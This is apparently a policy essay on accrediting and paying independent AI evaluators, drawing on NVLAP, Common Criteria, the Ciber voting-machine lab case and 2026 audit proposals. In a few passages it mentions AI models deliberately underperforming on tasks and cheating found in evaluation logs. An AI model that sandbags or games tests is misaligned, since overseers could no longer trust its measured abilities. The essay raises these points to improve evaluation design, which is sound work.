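Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001), the first accreditation lasts a year. Assessors return during the first renewal year and every two years afterward, and NVLAP can visit without warning. A suspended laboratory may not use NVLAP's logo in the affected area until it has fixed the problem. If NVLAP proposes to revoke an accreditation, the laboratory has 30 days to appeal to the director of NIST. NVLAP lists suspensions and revocations on its website.

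Proficiency tests would suit AI evaluation well. NIST could have each laboratory measure the same open-weight model on 100 tasks drawn at random from one pool. If one laboratory reported 40% and another 60%, they probably ran the test differently, because the gap is larger than the margin of error of about 14 points. NIST could also send out logs that contain known cases of cheating. If the logs contained only ten cases, a laboratory that overlooks one case in ten would still have a 35% chance of finding them all. NIST would need to include about 30 to reduce that chance to about 4%.

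### What accreditation does not settle

NIST's handbook for cryptographic laboratories (2022) describes accreditation as "a finding of laboratory competence and proficiency in conducting testing" and warns that it does not guarantee a laboratory's performance. An assessor who visits every two years can see how the staff work, but not whether they were equally careful with every product they tested between visits.

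Accreditation also leaves the vendor choosing and paying the laboratory. Even a manufacturer's own laboratory may apply for accreditation, unless the testing program forbids it.

Checking that a laboratory follows a test does not make a bad test useful. This matters more for AI than for cryptography. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An accredited laboratory could run an unreliable test correctly and still mislead the people who rely on the result.

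### How a Common Criteria evaluation runs

The Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book, has relied on private laboratories for decades. More than thirty countries recognise its certificates. Patel, who used to perform these evaluations, says one can take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The vendor first writes a Security Target, which describes the part of the product the laboratory will examine and the security the vendor claims it provides. In the United States, those claims must exactly match a Protection Profile, a set of requirements that the national certification body publishes for that type of product.

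An evaluator then sets up the product by following the vendor's instructions and runs the prescribed tests. For a router, for example, the evaluator presents deliberately broken digital certificates to see whether the router rejects them for the right reason. The evaluator also looks for vulnerabilities and records evidence for every verdict. The laboratory sends a technical report to the national body, which reviews the work and issues a certificate.

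The public can read the Security Target and a certification report, but not the laboratory's technical report, so customers cannot easily tell whether a laboratory was thorough.

### Do vendors look for the easiest laboratory?

Security researchers Ross Anderson and Steven Murdoch argue that vendors have an incentive to do so. Patel summarises this criticism as describing a market for lemons, economists' term for a market in which buyers cannot judge quality and bad products drive out good ones.

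Suppose one laboratory charges $400,000, takes a year and finds most of a product's flaws. A rival charges $250,000, takes eight months and finds half as many. Both evaluations lead to the same certificate, so the vendor saves $150,000 and four months by choosing the rival. The vendor's customers would be better off with the first laboratory, but they don't choose the laboratory and can't see the difference. The thorough laboratory may eventually have to lower its standards or lose its business.

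Choice also gives a bad product more chances to pass. If every laboratory has a 30% chance of passing a product that should fail, a vendor that can try three of them has a chance of

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

of finding one that will. A vendor that already knows which laboratory is lenient would not even need to try several.

The critics can point to some embarrassing failures. Someone defeated a certified PIN-entry device for card payments by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal communication line. An attack this simple should worry anyone who relies on certificates, but it doesn't show that the laboratory was lenient, because the requirements may not have covered that line. The flaws in certified chips described earlier are ambiguous in the same way. Researchers have matched publicly disclosed vulnerabilities to certified products on a large scale. Using such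 data to compare laboratories, while allowing for the kinds of product each one tests, would provide much better evidence than any single device.

### Nine ways an evaluation can go wrong

Patel sorts recurring failures into nine types, following the order of an evaluation. They concern the scope of the evaluation, the match with the Protection Profile, claims the product does not meet, poor evidence, cryptography, functional testing, the search for vulnerabilities, setup instructions, and changes after certification.

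Some of these are mundane. A vendor copies claims from an older product's Security Target, and the evaluator finds that the new product supports nine encryption options, not the twelve listed. Another vendor's encryption algorithm is certified, but on a different processor. A third must show that its random numbers are good enough, but they come from another company's chip, and that company will not explain how the chip works.

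Other problems are harder to avoid. When a device correctly rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows the connection closing but not the reason, so the evaluator's notes have to serve as part of the evidence. Similarly, when an AI model fails a task, the log may not show whether it lacked the skill, ran out of tokens or deliberately underperformed.

Patel traces seven of the nine types to decisions the product's developers control. The other two, which concern the search for vulnerabilities and changes after certification, come from how the scheme works.

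This account is some evidence against the criticism that laboratories are too lenient. The evaluators it describes repeatedly send documents back, halt tests and reject certificates that do not quite fit. However, a laboratory can be strict about paperwork and still lenient about security, and someone bound by client confidentiality could not easily describe a laboratory that was lenient with a customer.

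Patel acknowledges that the work does not estimate how often each failure occurs, and that its first-hand experience comes from one evaluator at one laboratory in one country between 2019 and 2021. The standard has also changed since then.

### The voting-machine laboratory that lost its place

Accreditation did expose Ciber as a weak laboratory, but only after the company had tested most of the electronic voting systems in the United States.

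A 2002 law told the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, to set up testing and certification for voting systems. *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application* (Wilkey, 2007) explains that the commission first had to create a process to accredit independent laboratories, with NIST evaluating them. *Interim Accreditation* (Election Assistance Commission) reports that NIST's list of recommended laboratories was still not ready by 2006, so the commission adopted a temporary program that July. The commission accepted SysTest Labs and Wyle Laboratories but not Ciber.

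Drew (2007), in *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting*, reported that federal officials had found that Ciber, a laboratory that tested voting machines, was not following its own quality-control procedures and could not document that it was carrying out all the required tests. The federal Election Assistance Commission barred the laboratory in the summer of 2006, but Drew reported that it did not disclose the problem at the time. The public learned of it in January 2007, after the November elections. New York, which had hired Ciber to test its new machines, halted the work that month.

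Ciber tried to fix the problems, and a letter from the Election Assistance Commission (2007) acknowledged Ciber's response to a second assessment, carried out in December. In June the commission ended the application. It told state officials that Ciber had failed to report a change in key laboratory staff, a narrower reason than the original complaint (Election Assistance Commission, 2007). The commission had also found other faults, but it had closed the temporary program in February and saw no value in continuing.

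NIST's permanent program later accredited Ciber, according to Government Technology's *CIBER Granted Voting System Testing Accreditation*. The pressure may have led the company to improve, but the accreditation doesn't show whether the machines Ciber had already approved were sound.

EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that vendors largely paid for voting-machine tests and that the process was mostly closed to the public. So customers had little chance of noticing the missing records. The obvious lesson for AI is to accredit laboratories before governments rely on them and to announce any suspension immediately.

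### Who would choose and pay an AI auditor?

AI developers now mostly decide whether to allow an outside evaluation, who does it and on what terms. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring independent evaluators into their companies and give them access similar to that of employees. Anthropic then partnered with the consultancy Accenture. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that disagreements soon followed over what evaluators may publish.

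One response is to set conditions for the evaluators' work. Kalkar and colleagues draw on conditions that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, which cover matters such as access to a model's internal states and conflicts of interest. Under these conditions, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. Stosz and colleagues also found that developers sometimes allow very little time for a test. An ordinary contract can include such conditions, but unless they are compulsory, a developer that dislikes them can look for a less demanding evaluator.

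*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing that private auditors examine whole companies, including their security, their internal use of AI and how they make decisions about safety. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, which is roughly the best current practice. At the highest, they can rule out serious deception by the company.

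The researchers recommend the lowest level of audit for all advanced AI and the next level up for the leading developers, because the two highest are not yet feasible. An audit at the recommended levels could therefore fail to catch a company that set out to deceive its auditors, as Volkswagen deceived its regulators. Audit findings would expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example because the model had changed.

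Brundage and colleagues propose controlling the auditors through an accreditation program and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Companies would have to use standard terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and people who move between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before working on related matters. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but do not settle on one in their main recommendations.

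The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so that participating developers could not choose their own. In the earlier example, this would reduce a bad product's chance of passing from 66% to 30%. But a developer that wants to choose its auditor can decline to join, and the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

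Kalkar and colleagues would make the fee compulsory. They compare today's arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which badly understated the risk of securities backed by poor mortgages. US drug regulation is a better model because a public agency makes the decision, even though companies have paid fees towards the review of their drugs since 1992.

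Under their plan, an evaluation would work like this:

1. An oversight body decides which private organisations qualify, and for what kinds of evaluation.
2. Companies pay into a fund with separate management.
3. Qualified organisations bid for each job by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
4. A committee chooses between them. The company can object to a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it cannot pick the winner.
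5. The fund pays the evaluator as it completes each stage, whatever it finds.

If a company withholds evidence, the evaluator can report that it could not reach a conclusion, instead of passing the company. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access.

The plan is thorough, but it needs several institutions that do not exist yet. It could also be slow. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading companies, and a competition for each job could use up much of that time. The fund could avoid this by assigning an evaluator to each developer for a year at a time.

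Kalkar and colleagues also disagree with the usual focus on the most advanced models and on catastrophes. The same model can draft emails or screen job applicants, and they think only the screening may need an outside evaluation. They would limit each finding to the version and use that the evaluator tested. This avoids treating a certificate as a general endorsement, but it would do little about a dangerous model that has not yet reached customers. Brundage and colleagues cover that risk better, because their audits include a company's internal use of its models.

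Both papers have authors at organisations that evaluate AI or promote independent evaluation. Those organisations would gain work or influence if governments followed the papers' advice.

### Who audits the auditors?

Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. both use the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as a model. The PCAOB is a US nonprofit that inspects the firms that audit public companies. It inspects firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year and the others at least every three years. The law requires it to publish a report on each inspection, which is unusual among US regulators.

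Even this body may be vulnerable to capture. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that there is reason to suspect that its inspection program is under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. Though unproven, the suspicion suggests that another layer of oversight only moves the problem up a level unless outsiders can check that layer too. Published inspection reports give outsiders some material to check.

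### New state laws and the White House deadline

Some American states have begun to legislate on private verification of AI. California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency will designate verification organisations, but the law does not require developers to hire one. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies, but the law names no authority to approve them. Connecticut is running a small pilot in which companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

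The Connecticut approach resembles what Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* recommends. Government sets standards for outcomes, licensed organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and companies opt in for the legal certainty. Competition could keep prices down and encourage better methods. But if companies choose their verifiers, competition could also reward leniency, as critics say happened under the Common Criteria.

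At the federal level, the White House has set a much earlier deadline. On 3 December 2026 it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The timetable implements a voluntary accord from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what those auditors should check.

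In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article about a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and so would benefit from stricter rules about who can do the work. The concern is still reasonable, since Ciber had years of experience and most of the market when the commission looked at its records.

### Bills that would create public evaluators

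Several proposals in Congress would give the government a larger part in testing. None of them is law.

In autumn 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an evaluation program inside the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to submit any model above a computing-power threshold before releasing it. The proposal comes closest to a public evaluator that does the tests itself.

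Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe two newer proposals. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Approval would depend on test results, which a regulator could get from its own staff or from a private laboratory.

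Other bills rely on private organisations that hold a government licence. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026, licensed organisations would assess the largest developers every six months. The Commerce Department would issue the licences, and CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. By December, Representative Lori Trahan had a revised FRONTIER Act, which Hashim and colleagues say sets no binding federal safety standards.

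An earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license the verifiers and would protect them from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This protection would encourage organisations to enter a risky business, but it would also remove one of the few penalties for careless work.

Federally funded research centres could also act as outside assessors, a middle course that the Federation of American Scientists suggests in a separate proposal about the classified hacking benchmark. The Federation objects that the same officials now set the standard and judge models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Because the centres are publicly funded, they would not need to please developers. However, people from such centres also worked on the Orange Book evaluations, which were very slow.

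### What would the state still have to own?

In cryptography testing, the government kept control of the test requirements, the algorithm server and the final review. A lenient laboratory can't change the server's answers, and government reviewers send careless reports back with questions. It therefore matters less which laboratory the vendor chooses.

The table shows what the main AI proposals offer in place of each.

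| Proposal | Test requirements | Shared test tool or items | Review of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Auditing standards with final government approval; auditors choose the methods | Funding for research into audit methods | An overseer that can revoke accreditation |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Minimum standards for auditors | Not among its four recommendations | Government oversight of auditing firms |
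| Kalkar and colleagues | Minimum requirements from a standards body | Test materials from research or measurement institutes | An oversight body that receives every full report and checks some in depth |

The conditions Stosz and colleagues set out for evaluators concern how they work and would not replace any of the three. The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced, would provide test requirements through CAISI. The minimum standards promised in the White House accord are for companies' internal controls, not for testing models.

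The three proposals are weakest in the middle column. They cover in detail who may test, but none of their main recommendations includes a public test service like NIST's algorithm server. Without one, two accredited laboratories could use different harnesses and token budgets and report very different scores for the same model. A state could fix part of this problem cheaply by specifying a version of an open harness, such as Inspect, and publishing the settings every laboratory must use. Laboratories could still add their own tests.

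Secret test items are harder to share. Suppose each laboratory that holds a copy has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. With one laboratory, the annual risk is 2%. With ten, it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

A public body could reduce this risk by keeping the items on its own server and letting laboratories run tests there. Laboratory staff would still have to read some transcripts to find cheating, but they would not need copies of all the items.

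Final review might be easier for AI than for cryptography. NIST has had to handle hundreds of cryptographic modules at a time. If each of the six companies in the White House accord had two assessments a year, there would be twelve reports, and a public body could review every one instead of a sample. A $5 million annual budget for the review team would come to about $420,000 per report, in the same range as a Common Criteria evaluation. The companies could pay this as a compulsory fee without choosing their reviewers.

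The reviewers would need to rerun some tests as well as read the reports. If a laboratory reports that a model could not break into a simulated network, for example, they should be able to repeat some of the attempts with a larger token budget and see whether the result changes. That takes engineers, sandboxes, access to the model and a harness they understand. A state that leaves the testing to private laboratories therefore still needs a technical team, though a much smaller one.
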